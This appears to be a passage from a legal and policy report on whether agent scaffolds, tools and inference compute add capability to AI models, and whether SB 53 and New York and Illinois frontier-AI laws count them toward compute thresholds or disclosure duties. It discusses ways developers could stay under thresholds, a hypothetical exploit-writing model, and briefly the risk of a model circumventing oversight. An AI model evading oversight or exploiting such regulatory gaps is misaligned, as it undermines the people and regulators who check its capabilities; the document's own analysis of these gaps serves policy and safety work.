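*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) is more direct evidence against the claim about weak models. Stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and all 72 runs beat its unaided score. The best scaffold raised the score from 0.489 to 0.912, and gains were smaller for stronger target models. According to the paper, the stronger model does the structural reasoning once, and the weaker model handles the rest. A model that could not devise a good procedure may still be able to follow one, in which case some of the ability came from the model that wrote the scaffold.

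The argument also relies on the fact that the most striking agents run on the strongest models. Goemans and colleagues concede this about Big Sleep and several other well-known systems. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) offers better evidence because its experiments held the time, hardware and model fixed. With GLM-5.2, one long session with a shell, files and a few helper tools won a medal in 62.5% of machine-learning competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of four elaborate published harnesses. With a much smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate harnesses did slightly better than the simple session, but the difference was within the margin of error.

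In the same study, replacing a chat interface with direct access to a shell and files had by far the largest effect of any change tested. Once a model has a computer to use, its own ability accounts for most of what it achieves. The famous examples also involve some selection, since a team hoping to find a new software flaw will normally start with the best model it can get.

When a scaffold adds only instructions, a good test would plausibly have found the capability before release. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) examines why better guidance can help a model when it supplies no new facts or general-purpose tools, and the simplest answer is that the model already had the ability but used it unreliably. But a tester has to find the right guidance. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds for GPT-4o on 300 software faults. The best scaffold solved 147, at least one of the five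 solved 184, and all five solved only 52. Five attempts with the best scaffold would probably have solved some of the extra 37. Even so, a developer that tested with one scaffold could easily have missed things the same model could do with another.

### The argument that they create it

Some of what an agent uses cannot be in its weights. They do not contain a password that a company set last week, this morning's list of unpatched servers or classified data that the developer never saw. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give a formal version of this point. Suppose a task requires a random string of m bits that a tool can look up. A model without the tool has to guess it, so

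chance of success without the tool = chance with the tool × 2^−m.

For a 128-bit access key, the multiplier is about 3 × 10^−39, and no amount of prompting would make up for that. This is close to true by definition, since nobody can guess a long random string, but it still shows that credentials, live data and restricted assets can add something no model's weights contain.

Lin and Xu make a separate argument about calculations that a model could carry out in principle. A program to check ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while working through the same check in prose takes tokens in proportion to how many numbers are checked. For any limit on the length of the text, some problems are therefore too large to work through in prose but can be solved by a program that fits within the limit.

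Many agents working together can do more work than one agent without being more skilled. For example, a thousand copies of an agent can inspect a thousand programs overnight, even if each does only what a single copy could do. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that choosing the best complete answer from several agents cannot raise quality above what the best agent could reach. Combining partial answers is more powerful than choosing among complete ones.

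*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves this for route-finding. For example, in a city with N junctions and one-way streets, the model only answers whether a street leads directly from one given junction to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the junctions reached so far, queries the model to find which others they lead to, adds those to the list and repeats until it reaches the destination or runs out of junctions. This takes at most N² queries (a million for 1,000 junctions) and memory proportional to N.

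Each question is trivial, but a model with a fixed number of layers cannot solve every such city by itself if its chain of reasoning can grow no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The proof depends on the conjecture that NL ⊄ TC⁰, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved. NL is the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory, and route-finding is among the hardest of them. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with majority-vote gates, can solve. Under standard assumptions, a fixed-depth language model can do no more than such a circuit.

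The scaffold creates capability here in a precise sense, but the result is narrower than it may sound. In a separate experiment on arithmetic, Gai and colleagues found that a model with a long enough chain of reasoning matched the scaffold, and today's reasoning models produce very long chains.

### An exploit without a network, and a model that forgets

A hypothetical model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, but has no network access. Before release, its developer tests it against a flawed program on an isolated machine, and the exploit works. Months later, an outside firm connects the model to the internet.

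The model could already write exploits, and the test revealed that skill. Connecting the agent to a network adds real targets and feedback, because the agent can now see which software a server runs and adjust a failed attempt. The developer could have learned a good deal about this by building a small test network, but it could not have learned that somebody would later give the agent a working password for a hospital's records. A report that the model can write exploits would describe the skill accurately but give little information about what the agent could accomplish with it.

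A model may forget its earlier work without added memory, like the agents in Lencevicius's experiment that lost a fact they could not look up again. Adding memory returns something the model had already found, much as the list of junctions does in the route-finding proof, and supplies no outside knowledge. The model can do every step, but it cannot finish the task without a record of its earlier steps.

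Both descriptions of the forgetful model are therefore defensible, and the choice between them hardly matters for a regulator. Memory is ordinary software, and the developer could have included it in the tests. A more useful question for a statute is whether the developer could reasonably have tried the addition before release. It could have tried notes, a shell or a longer run, but not another organisation's credentials, classified data or a scaffold that nobody has invented yet.

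### Does the base model still set the ceiling?

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that the base model limits what any scaffold can achieve, so the law is right to focus on the strongest models. Goemans and colleagues treat this as one of the two main objections to their position. They do not deny that frontier models may remain the most capable. They reply that additions raise what cheaper and more accessible models can do, so more people become able to cause serious harm even if the maximum capability stays the same.

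To illustrate the worry in Case C, suppose an agent becomes dangerous when it scores 70 on a test of hacking skill. A closely guarded frontier model scores 80, and an open-weight model scores 50. A new scaffold raises them to 85 and 72. The best available score rises only slightly, but anyone who can download the open-weight model and rent the hardware can now run a dangerous agent.

The reply seems right, though Goemans and colleagues do not estimate how many more people would become capable. One of their main examples of misuse is a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in 2025. That group was well resourced and was using a frontier company's product. Goemans and colleagues also expect complex scaffolds to bring larger gains on better models, which would widen frontier models' lead. Weaker models could still cross a fixed danger threshold in the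 meantime.

The ceiling is also hard to define. A scaffold can contain any program, including a chess engine or a second, stronger model. If every such scaffold counts, the first model's weights set no useful limit. If the only scaffolds that count are ones the model could write itself, the ceiling leaves out scaffolds like those in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, which stronger models wrote.

### How scaffolds become part of the weights

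Developers increasingly train models inside the scaffolds those models will later use. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) calls the model the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction, which condenses a long history. Software outside the model can also do this, but OpenAI trained this model to work with condensed histories before releasing it. Developers had already moved chain-of-thought reasoning from prompts into training in a similar way.

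*Co-Harness* (2026) turns the process into a cycle in which the harness improves in response to the model's failures, the model works inside the improved harness, and its successful runs become training data for the next version of the model. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) calls the boundary between adapting a harness and adapting a model "porous" for this reason. It also found that a weaker model can lose its fit with a harness if it only imitates an expert's complete runs, and that correcting the model at points it reaches in its own runs works better.

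How much a model can absorb from a harness is in dispute. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) reports that its trained models did at least as well without the harness as with it. On a legal benchmark, restoring the harness interfered with the model's learned method of comparing possible charges. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites Harness-Zero, a method that recovered more than 80% of the behaviours previously seen only with a specialised harness.

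Gai and colleagues found a firmer limit on how much of a scaffold's benefit a small model can learn through training. They ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, in a scaffold that called it 85 times for each competition mathematics problem and merged many attempts into one answer. With the scaffold, the model solved 43.6% of the problems. A copy trained on transcripts of those runs levelled off at about 36% when it had to answer in a single pass, but a model with 4 billion weights closed the gap.

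These findings may be compatible. The harnesses in *Training with Harnesses* impose fairly simple habits, such as planning before solving, while the 85-call scaffold does a lot of work outside the model. Gai and colleagues also found that models of the same size could learn simpler scaffolds much more easily. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training for coding agents now does much of what elaborate harnesses used to do, which would explain why the strong models in their study gained so little from such harnesses.

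Training cannot replace everything that a scaffold provides. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists access to the environment, stored state and safety controls among the things that the surrounding software must still supply. When a scaffolding technique is trained into the next model, its legal character changes, because it was an addition to the current model but is part of its successor's training. Tests of the successor should automatically capture the technique's effect, but the older model may already be running in someone's improved scaffold, with no new release to prompt another test.

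### Search with fixed weights and training at run time

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that people wrongly group together different uses of computing at run time. Making more attempts in an unchanged scaffold only searches among results the agent could already reach. Training at run time changes the weights and can extend what the agent is able to do. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold doesn't change the weights but may still reach new results, for example by writing a tool that lets it check repairs it could not check before. An auditor who looks only for changed weights would miss this kind of improvement.

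If quality runs from 0 to 1 and an agent starts at 0.6, its later gains can add up to at most 0.4, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. The agent could gain more than some fixed positive amount in every round only if quality had no maximum.

That makes the theory difficult to test with ordinary benchmarks. A score cannot exceed 100%, so gains will level off whether the agent is repeating itself, rewriting its tools or retraining its model. In the paper's experiment on 55 coding tasks, Claude Sonnet's average gain per round of revision fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, but the remaining unsolved tasks were also becoming fewer and harder. In a separate analysis of real development work, human programmers working before AI tools were available also made smaller changes as a session went on, in a similar pattern.

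The distinction is sound, because training at run time produces new weights and rewriting a scaffold does not. The claim that the two behave differently in practice is still a hypothesis. The paper does not measure either of its key assumptions, that rewriting a scaffold expands what a model can reach and that the weights impose a final limit, and it includes no experiment on training at run time. New weights can also lower capability as well as raise it. SEAL, one system the paper discusses, writes its own training data and then updates its weights, but its performance on earlier tasks declines as the updates accumulate.

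### What a pre-release test can bound

A successful test proves that a capability exists, at least with the tools and computing power the testers used, but a failed test proves much less. If an agent fails all 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success, which may be enough for a thief who can tell when a break-in has worked.

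Developers acknowledge that tests can understate what a model can do. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, quoted by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, describes any one-time attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The same paper reports that, according to Anthropic's policy, evaluation science cannot yet support a confident figure for the safety margin to leave above a test result. METR also regards its own measurements as reasonable lower bounds, according to Starace.

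Better elicitation can raise the lower bound. Google DeepMind's framework calls for scaffolds and extra inference compute in testing, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build. Questioning the model without a scaffold is a poor substitute for such testing. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers about a situation may not predict what an agent does in it, because the inputs, the available actions and how the interaction unfolds all differ. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary.

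Goemans and colleagues propose a more modest standard, which asks what an actor with given resources could elicit over a given period. A developer might test what a small criminal group could achieve in three months with $100,000 of computing and the scaffolds available at release. Even a good estimate would go out of date as scaffolds improved and computing became cheaper. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, developers' current frameworks mostly tie new assessments to training, such as the end of a training run or a large rise in effective compute. A better scaffold that appears between those events may not prompt a new assessment.

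## Does anything added after training count towards the compute thresholds?

Developers' testing policies are mostly tied to training, and so are the triggers of the frontier laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its trigger in section 22757.11, with three successively narrower definitions and a rule for counting compute.

An "artificial intelligence model" is an "engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy" and can infer from its input how to produce outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. A "foundation model" is an artificial intelligence model "trained on a broad data set", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model that its developer trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether on integers or on floating-point numbers.

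The counting rule includes the compute used for the first training run and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". Fine-tuning therefore counts even long after the first run. A scaffold would count only if "system" or "other material modifications" is broad enough to include it.

### The case for counting a scaffold

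The definition of an artificial intelligence model fits an agent better than a set of weights, because weights have no level of autonomy. In the invoice example, the scaffold's settings determined whether the agent stopped for approval, and the model's text changed the firm's code only because the scaffold carried out the edit. If the "system" is the whole agent, a new scaffold modifies it, and that modification is hard to call immaterial when it lets the agent complete a task it previously failed.

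The phrase "other material modifications" also does not refer to weights, although the same section defines "model weight". And the total "shall include" the listed computing, so one could argue that the list is incomplete.

However, the word "system" is weaker evidence than it looks. California's wording closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system, which many legislatures have borrowed. The word may be in SB 53 more because the drafters used a standard definition than because they made any decision about scaffolds.

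### Why the argument probably fails

Whatever "system" means, a frontier model must be a system *trained* with more than 10^26 operations. Programmers write scaffolds rather than train them, and running a model on a task is not training it.

Courts also commonly read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, a principle called *ejusdem generis*. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change a model's weights, so on this principle "other material modifications" would cover further changes to the model itself, such as enlarging it and continuing its training, but not software placed around it.

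The definition of "deploy" also suggests that combining a model with other software does not modify the model. To deploy a frontier model is to make it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". If combination were a kind of modification, listing it separately would add nothing. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes some harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software", which makes sense only if the model and that software are separate.

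Even if a court accepted a scaffold as a material modification, the scaffold would add little to the compute total. The rule counts computing used *for* the modification, and writing a scaffold takes almost none. An automated search for a better scaffold that ran 10,000 trial jobs of a million tokens each on a model with 400 billion weights would use about 8 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

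The total would grow substantially only if it also included customers' use of the finished agent. Suppose the model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, which leaves it 2 × 10^25 short. At two operations per weight for each token, customers would make up the difference after

(2 × 10^25) ÷ (2 × 4 × 10^11) = 2.5 × 10^13 tokens,

or 25 trillion. A popular service could plausibly process that many. The model would then become a frontier model because enough people had used it, with no change in what it could do, and it is hard to believe that the Legislature intended this.

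The "system" argument is stronger when a scaffold coordinates several trained models. Suppose a product combines two models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. If the product is one system, its training took a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. But the counting rule refers to "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model", which suggests that it counts one line of training at a time. Courts often read singular words as covering the plural, so this point is less secure than the others. The better reading is still that the product contains two models, both below the threshold.

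For a single model in a scaffold, the reading that excludes the scaffold from the compute count is much stronger. Courts have had little opportunity to test it. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) reports that only California's attorney general can bring civil enforcement actions under it. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027.

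### The sums, and Case C

The table applies the stronger reading to five hypothetical models, assuming that one company does all the training of each.

| What happens | Operations that count | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| First training of 8 × 10^25, then 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| First training of 8 × 10^25, then a scaffold and any amount of inference compute | 8 × 10^25 | No |
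| First training of 8 × 10^25, then five updates of 5 × 10^24 each | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes, at the fifth update |
| Two models of 6 × 10^25 each, coordinated by a scaffold | 6 × 10^25 for each model | No |
| Case C: training of 5 × 10^25, an elaborate scaffold and heavy inference compute | 5 × 10^25 | No |

The row with five updates shows that a cumulative total prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting a large amount of further training into small steps. After the fourth update, the total is exactly 10^26, which is still not "greater than" the threshold.

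The law can also cover a company before it reaches the threshold, because the definition of "frontier developer" includes someone who has begun training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power. The developer in the first row might therefore be covered from the start of training if it already planned to do the reinforcement learning.

The line between training and inference looks odd in reinforcement learning, where a developer runs the model on many tasks, often inside a scaffold, and uses the results to adjust the weights. The compute for those runs counts towards the thresholds, but compute would not count if the trained model later did the same tasks in the same scaffold for a customer, even if it used as many operations.

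In Case C, the original developer would have needed more than 5 × 10^25 further training operations to bring the model over the threshold. The user's inference compute does not count towards this shortfall, however much the scaffold improves the agent's performance, because the law counts only the operations used in training. Even if the user fine-tuned the model with 10^23 operations, the total would rise only to 5.01 × 10^25. The model is therefore not a frontier model in California, and the mandatory duties do not apply to it. The user is not a frontier developer either.

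The California Legislature knew that the threshold would leave out some dangerous models. It found that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed. Another finding states the aim of not burdening smaller companies. These findings make it harder to argue that a court should read the trigger broadly enough to cover Case C. But they concern the models themselves, and don't show that legislators considered how much a scaffold could increase an older model's capabilities.

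Growth in training compute will bring some similar models over the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An open-weight model that is as far behind the leaders in 2030 as the Case C model is now may well be covered. The Case C model itself will not be covered, even if people keep building better scaffolds for it, because its training is over.

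### New York's earlier trigger

New York first adopted a different test. According to A&O Shearman, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation if the computing cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

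Hochul had negotiated changes with legislators, who introduced an amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the original article. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the new version has neither the cost test nor the distillation clause.

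The earlier law's distillation clause could have covered the open-weight model in Case C, even at half the compute threshold, if the developer had distilled it from a frontier model. Training on that scale would very likely cost more than $5 million. The clause took some account of capability that came from outside the model's own training compute, but it would not have covered a scaffold, because distillation trains new weights and adding a scaffold does not.

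Under the current text, the developer of a distilled model counts the computing used to train it but not the far larger amount used to train the original model, because the distilled model is a new model and not a modification of the old one. The text leaves open whether the computing used to generate the original model's answers counts as part of the new model's training run.

New York's current definitions for January 2027, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), match California's on every point relevant to scaffolds. They use the same "system" wording, counting rule and definition of "deploy". Case C falls outside New York's law for the same reasons.

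### When one firm retrains another firm's model

Fine-tuning counts, but these laws are unclear about whose computing goes into the total when two unconnected firms train the same model.

Suppose a laboratory trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a start-up downloads it and adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. California's counting rule includes the original training run and does not expressly require one company to have done both stages, so the retrained model is plausibly a frontier model. The opposing view is that "the developer" in the rule means a single company that did both.

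Even if the model qualifies, the start-up probably isn't a frontier developer. California and New York define that term by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the frontier model, and the start-up has used only a fifth of the threshold amount. The laboratory has used nine-tenths, so its own model is also below the threshold. There would then be a frontier model but no frontier developer, and nobody would have to carry out the duties.

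The start-up's position is much the same if the original model was already covered. Suppose the laboratory used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the model and the start-up fine-tuned it with 10^23. The laboratory would remain the frontier developer of its own model. The start-up's version would inherit twice the threshold, but the start-up itself would have used only a thousandth of the threshold.

A regulator could reply that the definition of frontier developer refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the original training run. On this reading, a start-up that uses the laboratory's weights must also count the laboratory's compute as its own. But that gives little meaning to the words "the person has used".

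The Illinois General Assembly's enacted text does not contain those words. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model. That definition has the same counting rule as California's, so there is more room to include inherited compute.

Under this reading, a two-person company could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning the laboratory's 2 × 10^26 model for an afternoon. It would have to publish a transparency report when it released its version, because that duty does not depend on revenue. An Illinois court could avoid this harsh result by reading "using computing power" to mean the company's own computing, which the sentence also allows.

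Illinois legislators considered who counts as the developer of a modified model but left the question unresolved. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, provided that if an unaffiliated person modified a model, the original trainer was not the frontier developer of the modified version. It also made the unaffiliated person a frontier developer if that person met the rest of the definition. Two days later, she filed another *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which deleted both provisions, and neither appears in the enacted law.

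The deletion is weak evidence of what legislators wanted, because they may have disagreed with the sentences or thought them unnecessary. The sentence about unaffiliated persons would not have settled how to count compute, since it referred back to the same definition.

Illinois's text gives less support than California's to the "system" argument about scaffolds. The act doesn't define "artificial intelligence model" and borrows its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, so anyone relying on the word "system" would have to find it there. The statutory list of what counts suggests that a scaffold doesn't. Morrison Foerster's summary could give the impression that it might, because it describes the counting rule as covering the original training run and any material modifications, without mentioning fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.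 Case C is outside the Illinois law too.

### South Korea

South Korea's threshold raises similar questions, but its text is less certain. If the final decree keeps the draft's figure of 10^26, which Cooley reads as a cumulative total, a scaffold and inference compute don't count towards it, and Case C again falls short by half. Later fine-tuning would probably count, since the total is cumulative.

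The word "cumulative" alone does not make clear whether a firm that retrains a model must count the compute another firm used to train it originally. The signed decree may not contain this threshold, so the result for Case C in South Korea is provisional.

### Ways round a threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how a developer could produce a highly capable model without crossing a compute threshold. Ansari lists the paper's four techniques: fine-tuning an existing smaller model, reusing components of existing models, model expansion, and using more inference compute than would normally be efficient.

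The state laws partly address the fine-tuning problem by requiring a company to count its own fine-tuning, but a gap remains when the company starts from someone else's model. The laws are less clear about reused components. If a developer builds a new model around only the image-reading part of an old one, that part may not be a "preceding foundation model" in its own right, and its training compute might then be left out of the total.

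Model expansion means enlarging a trained model, for example by adding layers, and then training it further. The state laws would count both the original and the further training if one company does both. Expansion is still a loophole because the two stages together can take fewer operations than training the larger model from scratch.

Pistillo and Villalobos assume that expansion saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. Their reply, which follows the rationale they set out for fine-tuning and reuse, is to build the saving into the threshold. If an ordinary model is covered above 10^26 operations, an expanded model with equivalent training would need

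- 8 × 10^25 operations if expansion saves 20%;
- 2.4 × 10^25 operations if it saves 76%.

They propose a threshold for expanded models of 5 × 10^25 operations in the United States, which corresponds to a saving of one half, and 5 × 10^24 in the European Union. The model in Case C was trained with exactly 5 × 10^25 operations. If its developer had made it by expansion, any further training would take it over the proposed American threshold.

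This lower threshold would require regulators to know how a developer made its model, and savings vary so widely that a single figure would often be wrong. If the saving were 20%, the threshold would cover a model equivalent to an ordinary one trained with only 6.25 × 10^25 operations. If it were 76%, the threshold would leave out models equivalent to ordinary ones trained with up to about 2.1 × 10^26 operations.

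Extra inference compute is a different problem, because it involves no further training to count. Pistillo and Villalobos start from the amount of inference compute that goes with efficient training, which grows roughly with the square root of training compute. The square root follows from the two rules of thumb for training and running a model. If a developer uses about 20 tokens of training text per weight, a common guide to efficient training, then a model with N weights needs

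training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N².

Running the model takes about 2N operations per token, so that number rises with the square root of training compute. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, N is about 9 × 10^10 and each token takes about 1.8 × 10^11 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos give a rounder figure of about 10^11.

In the paper's example, a developer raises inference compute a thousandfold, from 10^11 to 10^14 operations, perhaps by letting the model reason for much longer or make many attempts at once. The model's compute total under the state laws would stay at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold.

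How much capability this adds is uncertain. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that makes heavy use of inference compute. He offers this compute-equivalent gain of 100 as a possibility, not a measurement. The LATS scaffold's estimated gain of more than 10 on a programming benchmark is better supported, though it comes from older models. A gain of that size would let a model trained with 10^25 operations match, on that benchmark, an unaided model trained with 10^26, the American threshold.

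## Must a covered developer assess and disclose the agents it builds?

The developer in Case A has trained a frontier model, so the state laws clearly apply to it. Months after releasing the model, it launches an agent with a terminal, a browser, memory and permission to work for hours, without changing the model's weights. Section 22757.12 of California's SB 53, which focuses on frontier models and their release, mainly determines whether the developer must assess or disclose the agent. The analysis below assumes that the developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so the full set of duties applies.

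### What the framework must cover

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. Scaffolds, tools and inference compute are not among them. The law leaves the content to the company. According to a California Assembly committee analysis of a mid-2025 version, the bill prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans, and the final text doesn't either.

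Two of the subjects the framework must cover still bear on the agent. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a frontier model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The word "could" supports testing the model with the tools it is likely to receive, because a model that can break into a server once it has a terminal has a capability that could pose a risk, even if it only talks about hacking in a chat window. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers foreseeable risks from a model's use. If the Case A agent was already on the company's product plan when it released the model, the company could hardly call that use unforeseeable.

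The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a frontier model or use one extensively in-house. This clause isn't limited to new models. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, and selling the agent does that, so the launch is plausibly a decision to deploy. The company could argue that it deployed the model months ago and has now added a product. Even if that argument fails, the law requires only a description of the company's approach, and a framework could provide for a single review per model.

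### Internal use before the launch

The developer's staff will probably use the agent before customers do, so the framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office.

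This is the California duty best suited to catching an addition made without retraining, because the summaries are due every quarter, whether or not the company releases a model. If staff start using the agent in January and the company assesses it in February, the next summary should cover it, even if customers don't get the agent until May. But the company only has to summarise assessments it has made, so it may have nothing to send if its framework doesn't require a new assessment when a scaffold changes. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so customers would not see them.

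### When is a model "substantially modified"?

The main public disclosure is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The basic report includes the release date, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards, satisfies the duty if it contains the required information.

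The Case A agent runs on an old model, so a report is due only if the agent makes that model a "substantially modified version". SB 53 doesn't define the phrase. The word "system" in the definition of a model again supports a broad reading, and section 5 directs courts to construe the act liberally to serve its purposes. A report on a supervised chatbot gives the public little evidence about an agent that works unattended on the same weights.

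The narrower reading fits the words better. The modification is to a frontier model, and the definition of "deploy" again distinguishes modifying a model from combining it with other software. The bill's digest also supports this reading. It describes an existing California law on training data that applies to a generative AI "system or service", or a substantial modification to one. Legislators could therefore have used a phrase that covers a product built around a model, but in SB 53 they referred to the model.

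However, the framework must explain how the developer decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The company therefore gives the first answer itself. Three hypothetical frameworks would lead to different results for the same agent:

- Under the first, a model is substantially modified only when further training changes its weights. The agent needs no report.
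- Under the second, any change counts if it raises the model's score on the company's hacking tests by at least 10 points, including a change of tools or permissions. The model scored 42 before release and scores 61 as an agent, so a report is due.
- Under the third, the company decides case by case. Outsiders cannot predict the answer or easily show that it was wrong.

The second framework would sometimes exempt the company from reporting, with good reason. If the company had tested the model with a terminal and memory before release and recorded a score of 58, the agent's score of 61 would fall within the margin, and the published assessment would already give a fair account of what the agent could do.

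SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company decides whether a model has been substantially modified, but it doesn't make the company's decision conclusive. The attorney general could argue that the statutory phrase has its own meaning and that a company's definition is too narrow. In Case A, that argument would face the textual objections above, so the developer probably doesn't have to publish a new transparency report unless its own framework treats the agent as a substantial modification.

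The company can also change the definition. Under the statute, it must publish the updated framework within 30 days of a material change to the framework. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes a duty to update the framework within 30 days of any material change, which might suggest that a new agent triggers the deadline. A developer could narrow its definition on 1 June, launch the agent on 2 June and publish the new framework with a justification by 1 July. The public would learn of the narrower definition after the launch. During that month, the website would still carry a framework the company no longer followed, which could itself mislead people.

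Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less don't have to write a framework, so they have no definition of their own to apply. They must still issue the basic report on a substantially modified model. But the civil penalties in section 22757.15 apply only to large developers, so smaller ones can't be fined under that section for failing to report.

### Misleading statements and enforcement

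SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. These prohibitions cover what the company chooses to publish about the agent, even when no transparency report is due.

If the Case A launch announcement claims that the company assessed the agent under its framework, but the only assessment tested the model without a browser or memory, that claim may be false. An announcement that only lists the agent's features is much safer, because the ban applies to statements and creates no general duty to speak. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

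A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, though penalties for several violations would add up. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework commits a separate violation, and the exemption for good-faith statements doesn't cover that.

Detecting a violation is harder. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach more favourably, as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. ARI's objection seems stronger for an agent launched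 between model releases, because the state receives no routine record of the launch to compare with the framework.

A whistleblower could partly fill that gap. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. A tester who knows the company skipped a promised assessment of the agent could report this to the attorney general. This part of the act defines catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models, so it also protects these employees at a frontier developer when they report on agents built on models below the compute threshold.

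### What companies have promised

A vaguer company framework leaves less to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best of the 12 companies' commitments on each criterion would have scored 54%.

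The median score was 17% for analysing and evaluating risk, the part of the assessment closest to capability testing. Combining the best commitments in that part would have scored only 39%, the lowest such figure for any of the four parts. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a low score doesn't show that a company tests badly, but it does mean that outsiders have less to hold the company to. If SB 53 covered a company that committed to as little in its framework as Cohere did, the attorney general would have trouble finding a commitment that the company could break by launching an agent.

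The same paper explains that a framework needs to look beyond new models because better scaffolding can call for new safeguards even if the model's capabilities stay constant. Later frameworks have only partly taken this up. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues examined Anthropic's version 3.4 (in effect from 8 July 2026), Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (in effect from 17 April 2026) and OpenAI's version 2 (April 2025). They found that frontier frameworks mostly tie reassessment to training, and that the frameworks themselves treat gains from scaffolds as an open problem.

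The three companies already use strong scaffolds in their testing. But as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe the companies' frameworks, none makes the launch of a better agent on an old model a standard reason to retest.

Under SB 53, a company that promises to reassess every major scaffold can face a penalty for missing one. This gives companies a reason to leave this gap open by promising to reassess scaffolds only "as appropriate," which lets them defend almost any decision.

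### What an agent's system card can show

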